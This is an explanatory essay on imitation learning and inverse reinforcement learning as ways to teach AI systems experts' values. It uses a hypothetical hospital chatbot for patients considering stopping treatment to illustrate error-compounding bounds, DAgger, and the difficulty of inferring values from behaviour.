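# Teaching AI systems expert values through chosen demonstrations

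## What it means to teach values by demonstration

In teaching by demonstration, people train an AI system by showing it the behaviour they want instead of describing it. An expert handles a series of situations, a developer records what the expert does in each, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its behaviour resembles the record. Engineers were using the method to steer a van by the late 1980s, and chatbot training now usually includes it as an early stage.

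Developers who recruit professionals for this work usually want the system to learn professional judgement as well as correct answers. Professional judgement is the trained ability to weigh considerations, and decide which matter more, when no rule settles the case. A physician answering a frightened patient gives facts, but also decides how much to say at once, how hard to press and whose wishes come first. A system that copies the answer may or may not acquire the judgement needed to answer a different patient equally well. This is less certain when there are few experts, because each one's habits then make up a large share of what the system can copy.

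A hypothetical case illustrates these definitions. A hospital wants a chatbot for patients who ask about stopping a treatment, such as dialysis, chemotherapy or a blood thinner. Together, three physicians write 80 example replies to patient messages, as clinicians have written answers for ChatGPT, and the hospital's developers train an existing language model on them. One of the messages comes from a 74-year-old woman who has dialysis three times a week. She writes that she is tired of it and asks whether stopping would be wrong.

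### Demonstrations, policies and cloning

A demonstration is a recorded example of the desired behaviour that pairs a situation with what the expert did or wrote. The woman's message and the physician's reply form one demonstration. An expert-selected demonstration is one that an expert wrote, corrected or picked out as a model of good practice. All 80 replies meet that description, but a transcript of an ordinary morning in the clinic would not.

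A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its action or answer in each situation. In current systems it is usually a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Imitation learning is any method that trains a policy from demonstrations instead of from a stated goal or reward. Behavioural cloning, the simplest such method, is ordinary supervised learning with the situation as the input and the expert's action as the label to predict.

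Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe an early case from 1992. Three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times through the same seven-stage plan, from take-off to landing, while the software logged about 90,000 control actions along with airspeed, altitude, heading and other readings. A second program then searched the log for rules. One rule, drawn from one pilot's take-offs, was roughly to wait for the plane to start moving, then pull back hard on the stick until the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon. Rules like this, one set for each control in each stage, made up an autopilot that flew very smoothly.

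Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers train the model further on prompts paired with good answers. The prompt takes the place of the cockpit readings, and the answer that of the stick movement. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) draws the same comparison and adds that the "expert" is sometimes a larger, well-trained model.

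### The loss, and one step of training

Training needs a number to push down, the loss. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss for fine-tuning as a plain sum. With x_i for the i-th patient message, y_i for the physician's reply, θ for the model's weights and N for the number of demonstrations (80 here), it is

L(θ) = − Σ_{i=1}^{N} log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

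The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the expert's answer to a prompt, summed over the data. A language model generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so each token in the reply adds its own term to the loss.

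In each training step, the program takes a few of the 80 pairs and runs each message through the model, followed by the physician's reply. At every position in the reply, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss depends on the probability it gave the token the physician wrote. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The program then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the total loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This makes the physician's wording a little more probable after that message and similar ones. Other wordings become less probable, since the probabilities at each position must sum to one. During training, the model always continues from the physician's earlier words, but in use it continues from its own, so small errors can build on one another.

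The fine-tuning formula has no separate term for values. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The sample answer apologises, gives a reason and offers a new date, which they say fits with politeness and professionalism. Fine-tuning uses only the text of that answer, so courtesy is represented only by the tokens of the apology, each of which counts exactly as much as a token of the date.

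Zeng and colleagues also show that minimising the expected loss has the same solutions as minimising

E_x [ D_KL( π^E(·|x) ‖ π(·|x; θ) ) ]

where π^E is the expert's policy, π is the model's, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Taken in this direction, the divergence heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something the expert does, so the fitted model spreads itself over everything in the demonstrations. This matters when "the expert" is really three people. Suppose two of the physicians would open by asking the woman what she hopes for, and the third by explaining what happens after dialysis stops. If the data contained their replies in equal numbers, the best-fitting model would open the first way two times in three. It would reproduce the disagreement at its original proportions, without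 anyone having settled it.

The physicians' replies also train a model that already has learned behaviors. Chopra fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the other. The model's internal activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 with their earlier state, where 1 means no change of direction. But when a sparse autoencoder broke the activations into many separate features, similarity fell as low as 0.557, and some of the features that changed were unrelated to the task. The low figure may be partly due to the autoencoder, which researchers had trained on the model before fine-tuning and which may fit the altered model less well. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that training on 80 replies about stopping treatment changes only what the chatbot writes about that subject.

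### Why show instead of tell

The hospital could ask its physicians for rules, but the builders of expert systems, programs that reason from rules taken from specialists, tried this from the 1960s onwards and found it slow. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the builders of MYCIN, a program that advised on infections, gives a typical rule: if a rod-shaped, gram-negative, anaerobic organism is found in the blood and probably entered through the gut, there is strong evidence (0.9) that it is *Bacteroides*. The team got such rules by repeating a six-step loop. The expert told an engineer what to add, the engineer changed the program, reran old cases and took any problems back to the expert, and the expert then tried new cases until something else went wrong. Quinlan, who wrote the rule-finding program in the flight experiment, estimated that such interviews usually produce a few rules per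 person per day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands.

Some of the delay had ordinary causes. MYCIN's builders spent much of their early time rewriting code, and the engineers had to learn enough medicine to ask sensible questions. But some of the knowledge had never been written down. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum described PUFF, a program that used 535 rules to interpret lung-function tests. The rules came from a single expert physiologist, and no medical textbook of the time recorded them.

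Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "we can know more than we can tell". Behavioural cloning developed partly as a way around this problem. *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) starts from the observation that operators of complex systems often cannot completely describe their skills but can demonstrate them.

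Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared telling with showing in maths tutoring. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and used the interviews to write a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, 320 conversations in which both a novice and an expert had answered a mistake, and asked it to write out how the experts think. They then gave people who had never tutored maths one of the two guides, and scored their replies against the experts' on a ten-point scale.

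| What the novices received | Average shortfall against experts |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
| Guide that GPT-4o wrote from the conversations | −0.09 |

Most of the advantage over the interview guide lay in how caring the replies were. On usefulness the two did not differ significantly.

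GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the scores should be read with some caution. In a companion test, it rated its own replies, written with the conversation-based guide, 0.68 points above the experts' replies, so a high score does not simply mean that a reply resembles an expert's. Some of the warmth may also have come from the model, since the guide it wrote without any conversations included two steps about caring. But that guide did no better than the interviews, and the conversations clearly improved on it. The experts' replies therefore seem to have contained usable information that the interviews missed.

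### Skill and values

Skill is the ability to do the task, while values here means what a person gives more weight to when goods conflict. Suppose two physicians reply to the woman on dialysis. One explains what stopping would do to her body, suggests changes that might make the sessions easier, and asks her not to decide until she has seen her kidney doctor. The other asks what a good month would look like for her and tells her plainly that the choice is hers. Both replies can be accurate, clear and kind. More medical knowledge would not resolve the difference between the physicians, because they differ over how to weigh a longer life against her wish to stop treatment.

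The argument from tacit knowledge applies most clearly to skill. In Sammut's example, the best dockside crane operators handle a load on a swinging rope better than automatic controllers do. They cannot explain how they do it, but they are usually conscious of their goals and sub-goals. If values were like goals, experts could state them.

A physician can readily name goals such as longer life, comfort and the patient's own wishes, but it is harder to say how much of one to give up for another in a particular case. Experts had a similar difficulty in the MYCIN project. Its builders had expected them to write each rule on its own, but *Knowledge Engineering* reports that some wanted to see similar rules first, largely because they found it difficult to put a number on the strength of a new one. They could judge whether a piece of evidence was stronger or weaker than another. The parallel is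 loose because those numbers measured the strength of evidence, not the importance of goals, but it suggests that experts may find it easier to compare cases than to give general weights.

A system can also learn a skill from demonstrations without learning the goal behind it. Bain and Sammut point out that the flight clones did not represent goals at all. The researchers had divided the flight into stages themselves, and their hand-written code switched from one stage's rules to the next. The clones learned the pilots' reactions from the data, but the purpose came from the researchers. A modern language model can represent far more than a set of if-then rules can, and it may well represent something like a goal, but the fine-tuning loss does not require it to.

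A reader can't tell from a demonstration whether the expert values something for its own sake or as a means to something else. A tutor may praise a child's effort because praise works, or because the tutor cares about the child's confidence for its own sake, and would write the same words in either case. Inverse reinforcement learning is an attempt to recover this difference by inferring a reward function (a numerical score that stands for what someone is trying to achieve) from behaviour.

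### Three choices that put values into the data

Values enter the hospital's data through the choice of experts, cases and answers, and the physicians control only part of this.

The hospital chooses who counts as an expert when it recruits. Its three physicians might be a kidney specialist, a cancer specialist and a palliative care doctor, whose field is the comfort of seriously ill people. Replacing the palliative care doctor with a second cancer specialist would change the replies. A dialysis nurse also knows a good deal about such patients, as does a person who stopped treatment and whose family lived through it, but neither writes any replies. The hospital must also decide whether to pool the experts' replies. In the flight experiment, the researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because the pilots flew the same plan differently. A pilot can hold altitude by adjusting the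 throttle, which is the preferred way, or by constantly correcting the pitch. With about 27 replies per physician, the hospital will probably pool them.

Somebody also has to pick 80 messages out of the thousands that patients might send. If 60 of them concern blood thinners, where stopping is often clearly dangerous, the replies will mostly urge patients to continue treatment, and the model may lean toward the same advice for the woman on dialysis. If every message comes from a calm adult writing about their own care, no reply shows what to do when a parent asks about a child, or when the wish to stop looks like a sign of depression. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called a distribution shift. Bain and Sammut found that a clone could fail entirely when it encountered one. A chatbot would more likely still produce a fluent reply, but from habits it didn't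 learn from the three physicians.

The last choice is which of the drafted answers to present as good. If the kidney specialist and the palliative care doctor have both answered the woman, the hospital may keep one reply or have an editor blend them. Researchers make such choices all the time, often for sound technical reasons. Where two experts had answered the same pupil's mistake, Cho and colleagues kept the higher-scoring answer in their test with novices, to set the novices a harder standard. They also rewrote the definition of a useful reply to favour guiding pupils towards their own corrections over giving them the answer. This preference reflects a view about the purpose of teaching, one that many teachers would share.

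Software can also make the selection. The rule-finding program in the flight experiment pruned rare and inconsistent actions, which is why its autopilot flew so smoothly. Pruning worked there because a pilot's stray corrections are mostly noise. But a physician who departs from her usual advice in two replies out of 27 may have been careless, or may have noticed something about those two patients, so pruning those replies could discard good judgment.

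Experts can also convey their judgement to a model in other ways. In preference comparisons, an expert marks the better of two answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the preferred one. Zeng and colleagues describe this as typically cheaper than collecting demonstrations. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written by experts, that a person or another model uses to score each answer. A written specification, such as a constitution or model spec, describes how the model should behave and why. Experts who help write one have to put into words the kind of judgement that the MYCIN team spent years drawing out of specialists.

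## What theory says about copying an expert's behaviour

The mathematics of behavioural cloning predates chatbots, and most of it concerns one weakness. A clone learns from the situations its expert encountered, but once it is in use, its own actions help determine which situations it encounters next.

### A driver who never went wrong

ALVINN, a small neural network, steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes the first version, which was trained on simulated road images. His *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned from a human driver. The network received a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and had 30 outputs, each representing a steering direction. While someone drove at about 4 miles per hour, a program trained the network to predict the driver's steering from the current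 image. After about five minutes, the network could steer the van by itself at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were new to it.

Pomerleau saw a problem with using the driver's record unaltered. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the record never showed the van near the edge or how to steer it back. The network would sometimes stray when it drove, and would then have no example to copy.

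Pomerleau solved this with geometry. For each camera image, his software made 14 more, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, as if the van were in a different position on the road. It then used a formula to calculate the steering for each one, assuming the correct steering would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The formula supplied the examples of recovery that the driver's ordinary driving lacked. The hospital in the dialysis example has no such formula. Its physicians write good replies to patients' messages, but nobody can calculate what they would write after the chatbot had misunderstood or frightened a patient.

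ALVINN also learned to steer by a cue that no driver meant to teach. It was trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, and it drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side in the other. Pomerleau examined the network's hidden units and found that it was steering mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. During training, its steering had matched that of a driver who was presumably watching the road.

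### How a small error rate grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much straying can cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and each step has a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). Write J(π) for the expected total cost when the clone acts and J(π^E) for the expected total cost when the expert does. The clone's error rate, ε, is the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert reaches. Their bound is

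J(π) ≤ J(π^E) + T²ε

The argument is easiest to follow for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε_t be the clone's error rate at step t on the expert's path. These rates average ε, so they sum to Tε. Until its first mistake, the clone has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still on the expert's path, and the probability that it makes its first mistake at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the training error gives no information about how the clone will behave. The worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake might come gives

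extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t · T = T · Tε = T²ε

With T = 50 steps and an error rate of ε = 0.01, a clone whose mistakes had no effect on later steps would make half a mistake per run on average. The bound is 50² × 0.01 = 25 mistakes, or half the task. A clone can reach this bound if it goes wrong on the first step in half its runs and never again on the expert's path. Its error rate over 50 steps is still 1 in 100, but if the first mistake makes every later step wrong too, half the runs fail completely and the average is 25 mistakes per run. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps instead, about 40% of runs contain at least one, and the average is about 11.

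A chatbot's reply can go wrong in the same way if each token counts as a step. If the chatbot begins its answer to the woman on dialysis by saying it is sorry she has decided to stop, the rest of the answer is likely to assume she has made that decision, when she hasn't. None of the 80 replies begins by misreading a patient and then corrects itself, because a physician who noticed the mistake would have deleted it.

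*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a similar example by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. When the model is in use, the previous item is its own guess, so an error persists until a second error happens to reverse it. With an error rate of 1%, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of about 9.4 wrong items in a sequence of 50.

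These are worst cases, and many mistakes do no lasting harm. If the chatbot writes "exhausted" where a physician would have written "tired", the rest of the reply can continue as before. T²ε doesn't account for this because it is derived by assuming that nothing the chatbot does after departing from the expert is useful.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert labels the situations it gets into. In the hospital a step would be a whole message, since no physician could label single tokens, and the procedure would run like this:

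1. The three physicians write their 80 replies, and the developers train the chatbot on them.
2. The chatbot holds conversations with people playing patients, and software saves every point at which it had to reply, however badly the conversation was going.
3. For each saved point, a physician writes what they would have said next.
4. The developers add these new demonstrations to all the earlier ones and retrain the chatbot on the whole pool.
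5. The team repeats the conversations, labelling and retraining for several rounds, then keeps the version that does best on a separate set of test conversations.

The physicians never have to take over a conversation, although the algorithm can optionally have the expert act part of the time in early rounds. The retrained chatbot has trained on examples of how to continue after its typical mistakes.

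The guarantee depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues first show that a policy with error rate ε in the situations it reaches by itself satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π^E) + uTε

The proof replaces the expert with the clone one step at a time. It compares a run in which the clone handles the first t steps and the expert handles the rest with a run in which the clone handles one more step. The two runs differ only in who chooses the action at that step. The cost changes only if the clone and the expert disagree about that action, and then by at most u. Adding up the changes over all T steps gives at most uTε.

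The DAgger paper then shows that, after enough rounds, at least one of the method's policies comes within a constant of this figure. If an expert can usually correct a mistake at a cost of 2, then 50 steps at an error rate of 0.01 give an extra cost of 1, plus that constant, instead of 25 for plain cloning. The advantage may be smaller than this because the ε in DAgger's bound is the error of the best single policy on the pooled data, which includes messy situations and may be harder to fit. The advantage disappears if u, the cost of recovering from a mistake, is as large as T, the number of steps. This can happen when a mistake is irreversible. For example, if a patient stops taking her blood thinner because of a bad reply, later messages may not undo the harm.

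In their main experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a kart in a racing game on a track floating in space. Plain cloning did not improve as a human expert drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's controller almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the clone often got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's controller also got stuck in early rounds, but it learned to get out because the expert labelled those moments. On handwriting recognition, where each guessed letter has only a small influence on the next, DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. This smaller gain fits the theory that cloning does badly when errors feed into later steps.

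DAgger needs far more of the expert's time than a single batch of demonstrations does. The number of rounds its guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to uT, assuming unlimited data in each round. With a small, fixed number of runs per round, the proven number of rounds grows with the square of uT, though Ross and colleagues expected a sharper analysis to reduce this. Suppose a conversation has 10 chatbot messages, and u and the constants are all 1. Ten rounds of one conversation each would require 100 new replies from the physicians, more than they wrote in the first place, and the squared figure of 100 rounds would require 1,000. The physicians would also have to come back after every retraining.

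This labelling took little effort in the games. The kart controller updated its steering five times a second, so a round of about 1,000 labels covered a little over three minutes of driving. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each action exactly. A physician, by contrast, needs minutes to write one careful reply and may have little practice in rescuing a conversation that someone else has mishandled.

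### When plain cloning is enough

For years the T² bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged that argument with a new analysis of cloning with log loss, the loss developers use in supervised fine-tuning. They bound the error of the whole run at once, whereas earlier analyses bounded the error at a typical step and then multiplied it over the run.

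Log loss makes this possible because the terms it adds up amount, apart from a part that no policy can change, to the log-probability of the complete run. Minimising the loss therefore means choosing, from all the policies the model can represent, the one that makes the expert's complete runs most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. A classical result then limits how far the clone's distribution over whole runs can lie from the expert's, and the limit depends on the number of recorded runs, n, and the size of the set of possible policies, |Π|. The length of a run does not appear in it. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the result also limits the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in the run. Leaving out constants,

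J(π) − J(π^E) ≤ R · log|Π| / n

where R is the range of the total cost, the most that one complete run can differ from another.

If the hospital judges each conversation once, as good or bad, then R is 1 and the bound doesn't depend on the conversation's length. If each step has its own cost, R equals T, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². For example, if T is again 50 and log|Π|/n is 0.01, using 0.01 as the error per step in the older bound gives 25. The new bound is 0.5 when each step has its own cost, and 0.01 when the hospital judges each conversation once.

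The result holds only if the model can represent the expert's policy, or one close to it, and the measure of complexity, log|Π|, does not grow with T. A language model meets the second condition in the sense that it uses the same weights for every token. Bain and Sammut's flight clones had separate rules for each stage, so they would have become more complex with every stage added. The expert's consistency also matters. If the expert varies, as physicians do, the general error bound shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the error can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

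Foster and colleagues also prove that, for experts who act consistently and policies that stay the same from step to step, no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions, even in forgiving environments. The kart experiment doesn't contradict this, because its controller was a linear formula applied to a 25-by-19-pixel image and almost certainly could not represent how a person steers.

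The theorem doesn't give the hospital a usable error figure for 80 replies. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a possible policy, log|Π| is about 11 billion, and dividing it by 80 gives a bound too large to be informative. Pretraining presumably narrows the realistic options a great deal, but the theorem doesn't account for that. It does give the hospital a reason not to assume that a fine-tuned model will fail in longer conversations, provided that the model can represent what the physicians do.

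### When the model cannot fully copy the expert

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) examine the case where that proviso fails, as it often does when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Their answer uses the expert's value function (a technical term unrelated to moral values), which gives the total reward to expect if the learner takes a given action in a given situation and the expert then takes over.

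A value function can be much simpler than a policy. One physician may open with "Hello" and another with "Good morning", out of habits that have nothing to do with the patient. A clone has to model these habits because they affect the probability of the text. They make no difference to the value function, since both greetings lead to equally good conversations.

Viano and colleagues present an algorithm, OVI, that needs to represent only the value function, as long as it can query the expert on the learner's own path. It builds a policy one step at a time. At each step, it follows the policy learned so far, asks the expert what they would do in the situations it reaches, and adjusts its choices until no value function in a set of candidates assigns the expert a much higher value than the learner. It never observes rewards and does not need to identify which candidate is the true one.

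They also prove that the queries are necessary. Without stronger assumptions, any method that learns only from recorded runs needs an amount of data that grows with either the number of possible situations or the complexity of the expert's policy. Some well-known value-based methods can fail in this setting even with unlimited recordings.

In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that used only recordings. Each method had 10 expert runs or 10 rounds of queries, and the experiments did not involve human experts. OVI's lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The guarantee requires many queries. With the total reward held fixed, the bound on queries grows with the fifth power of the number of steps, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by 16. Three physicians cannot answer that many queries,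 though a large model can.

### What cloning does with a split

All these results treat "the expert" as a single policy. When the hospital pools its physicians' replies, that policy is a mixture of the physicians' approaches, equivalent to one physician who picks among them at random.

The loss formula shows why a clone keeps the mixture's proportions. Suppose that, of ten replies to messages like the one from the woman on dialysis, six open with the question about her hopes and four with the explanation of what happens after dialysis stops. If the model gives the first opening a probability p, the loss on that choice is

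L(p) = −6 log p − 4 log(1 − p)

The loss is 6.93 at p = 0.5 and 9.84 at p = 0.9. It reaches its minimum of 6.73 at p = 0.6, where the slope −6/p + 4/(1 − p) is zero. So a model trained on 60/40 data learns a 60/40 split, as long as it can fit the data and nothing in the messages reveals which physician is answering. More replies in the same proportions would only make the learned split more precise.

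The reply a patient sees depends on how the developers turn these probabilities into text. If the software samples from them directly, about 600 of every 1,000 women who send this message will get the question and 400 the explanation. The physicians may have had reasons for choosing one opening or the other, but the software chooses by chance, regardless of those reasons. If the software always takes the most likely option, all 1,000 women get the question, and they cannot tell that four in ten of the physicians' replies opened with the explanation instead. Developers often use a setting called temperature to get something in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60% option comes up about 69% of the time.

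The most likely text may not express the majority's view. Suppose the six replies that ask about her hopes begin in three different ways, each with a probability of 0.2, while the four explanations all begin with the same words, which therefore have a probability of 0.4. The most likely opening is then that of the explanations. Choosing the most likely token at each step favours the physicians whose wording is most uniform.

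Other losses treat disagreement differently. The kart controller predicted one steering number by least squares, which aims at the average. If 60 drivers in 100 steered fully left around an obstacle (−1) and 40 steered fully right (+1), the best prediction would be −0.2, which is nearly straight ahead. ALVINN's 30 outputs avoided this problem. As Pomerleau explains in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, they can be read as a probability distribution over directions, and the van followed the centre of the highest peak. Log loss also keeps the alternatives separate. But with either loss, a system can work out which alternative suits a particular patient only if the demonstrations show what the choice depends on.

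### Close to the expert, right or wrong

The bounds compare the clone's cost with the expert's, and Ross and Bagnell's result holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step. The cost can stand for medical harm, for a patient's feeling that nobody listened, or for a blend of the two that no one has put into words. A close enough copy does almost as well as the physicians by any such standard, which is useful to a hospital that cannot write down everything it cares about.

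Foster and colleagues do not assume that the expert is optimal. Their theorem applies equally to a poor expert, and a clone that copies one with few errors will do almost as badly. If all three physicians press patients too hard to continue treatment, a clone with an error rate of zero will press just as hard. Improvements also count as errors. If a chatbot noticed a sign of depression that the physicians had missed, and replied differently because of it, its error rate would rise.

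Pomerleau had a mild version of this problem because his drivers sometimes steered wrongly for a moment. He replaced some of the stored examples at random in each training cycle so that the bad ones could not build up. That works for brief, rare lapses, but it would not remove a habit that appears in all of a physician's replies.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to separate good behaviour from bad when demonstrators differ in skill by unknown amounts. They model each demonstrator's data as a mixture of one optimal policy and one suboptimal policy. Demonstrator i's expertise level, α_i, is the probability that any given action of theirs came from the optimal policy. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. Because the demonstrators mix the two policies in different proportions, these predictions help sort the actions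 into two groups. In simulated control tasks, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained only on the optimal data, even when every demonstrator's expertise was between 0.05 and 0.15.

The sorting alone does not show which group is the good one, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert to label at least one example. For a robot's movements, this is easy to do and the answer is fairly clear. The model also assumes that there is a single best policy behind the data, so it treats every disagreement as a difference in skill. Two physicians might give the woman on dialysis different replies because they weigh a longer life differently against her wish to stop. The method could then class one physician as suboptimal, and which one would depend on whom the hospital asked to label the example.

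## What theory says about inferring the values behind the behaviour

A clone can match the physicians on messages like the ones they answered. But if a patient asks about a new treatment that none of the 80 replies mentions, it would help if the chatbot had learned what the physicians were trying to achieve. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer those aims from the replies, in the form of a reward function. A program can then look for the actions that score highest on that function, including in situations no expert has handled. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes the original argument for the method, that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

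### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. The model has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each action a, a table P_a of the probabilities of moving between states. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward for each state and the software searches for the best policy. Ng and Russell instead took the policy as given, assumed it was the best possible, and looked for the reward.

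Write a₁ for the action the expert takes in each state, and R for the list of rewards. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R is the total reward to expect from each state if the expert stays in charge. The first bracket compares where the expert's action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition therefore means that nobody could do better by departing from the expert's choice once and then following the expert again.

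Suppose the woman on dialysis is undecided. A physician can encourage her to try easier sessions, after which she continues treatment, or help her plan to stop, after which she stops. If the physician encourages her and nothing changes after that, the condition reduces to R(continuing) ≥ R(stopped). The physician might score the two outcomes 1 and 0.9, or 1 and 0.1. We can infer from the physician's choice that continuing scores at least as high as stopping, but not how much higher. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because every policy, including the physician's, is then optimal.

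Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward or adding 5 to each leaves the best action the same everywhere. But the difference in reward between the two outcomes matters for a second patient, whose sessions only an operation could ease. The operation works half the time and otherwise leaves her much worse off, which both versions of the physician would score as 0. Encouraging her to continue is then worth 0.5 on average, which is less than 0.9 but more than 0.1, so the two reward functions lead to opposite advice.

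Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among the candidates, as The Gradient explains. They preferred rewards that put the expert's action as far as possible ahead of the next best one, within a limit on reward size, and they penalised large rewards so that only a few states would have any. In the dialysis example, if rewards can range from −1 to 1 and the penalty is small, this procedure gives continuing a score of 1 and stopping a score of −1. The procedure makes this preference as strong as the scale allows, however strong the physician's own preference is.

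With a limited record of behaviour, Ng and Russell described each state by a few features and made the reward a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

For the hospital, the features φ might be expected months of life, pain, and how closely the care follows the patient's wishes. The weights α are the numbers that experts find hard to state. The algorithm starts with random weights and a random policy. It then repeatedly picks weights that put the expert's total reward as far as possible above that of the policies found so far, trains a new policy to do well under those weights, and adds it to those policies.

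A program of this kind can imitate an expert well without finding the right weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If a chatbot's patients end up on average with the same months of life, the same pain and the same respect for their wishes as the physicians' patients, any set of weights gives both the same score. This works only where the chatbot can reproduce the physicians' results. The weights matter again when a new treatment changes which combinations of outcomes are possible.

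### Values or mistakes

Ng and Russell assumed an expert who makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which represents everything that turns the person's aims into actions, including biases and false beliefs. The pair (p, R) explains a policy π if p(R) = π.

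In the dialysis case, suppose changes to the sessions really help 30% of patients like this woman. A physician encourages her to continue, and nobody knows why. The table gives two explanations, with each outcome scored from 0 to 1.

| | Accurate physician | Over-optimistic physician |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance that sessions get easier | 30% | 80% |
| Score for continuing, easier sessions | 1 | 1 |
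| Score for continuing, hard sessions | 0.6 | 0 |
| Score for stopping | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Expected score for continuing, as she sees it | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Expected score for continuing, at the true odds | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Both physicians write the same reply. The accurate one thinks a longer life is worth hard sessions. The over-optimistic one does not, but expects the sessions to improve. Given the true odds, a chatbot with the accurate physician's values would encourage the woman to continue, while one with the over-optimistic physician's values would help her plan to stop.

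More replies may not show what the physician values. If she also encourages a patient whose sessions nothing can ease, she may value a longer life, or she may wrongly believe that a way to ease them will be found. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because a planner may produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. This holds even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the problem is not a shortage of data.

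For any policy a system adopts, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work on corrupted rewards. They compare the problem of inferring values from behaviour to David Hume's argument that facts alone never establish what ought to be.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would generate the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations do very well:

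- The physician wants nothing, and would write these replies whatever she wanted.
- She wants only to write, in each situation, exactly the reply that she writes.
- She wants to avoid writing those replies, and always picks the option she likes least.

Any explanation has to reproduce the physician's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. These three explanations are only a few lines longer than that description. A sensible explanation probably has to add much more, such as how far she overestimates the odds and for which patients. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a faithful account of those people would have to include the size of each effect.

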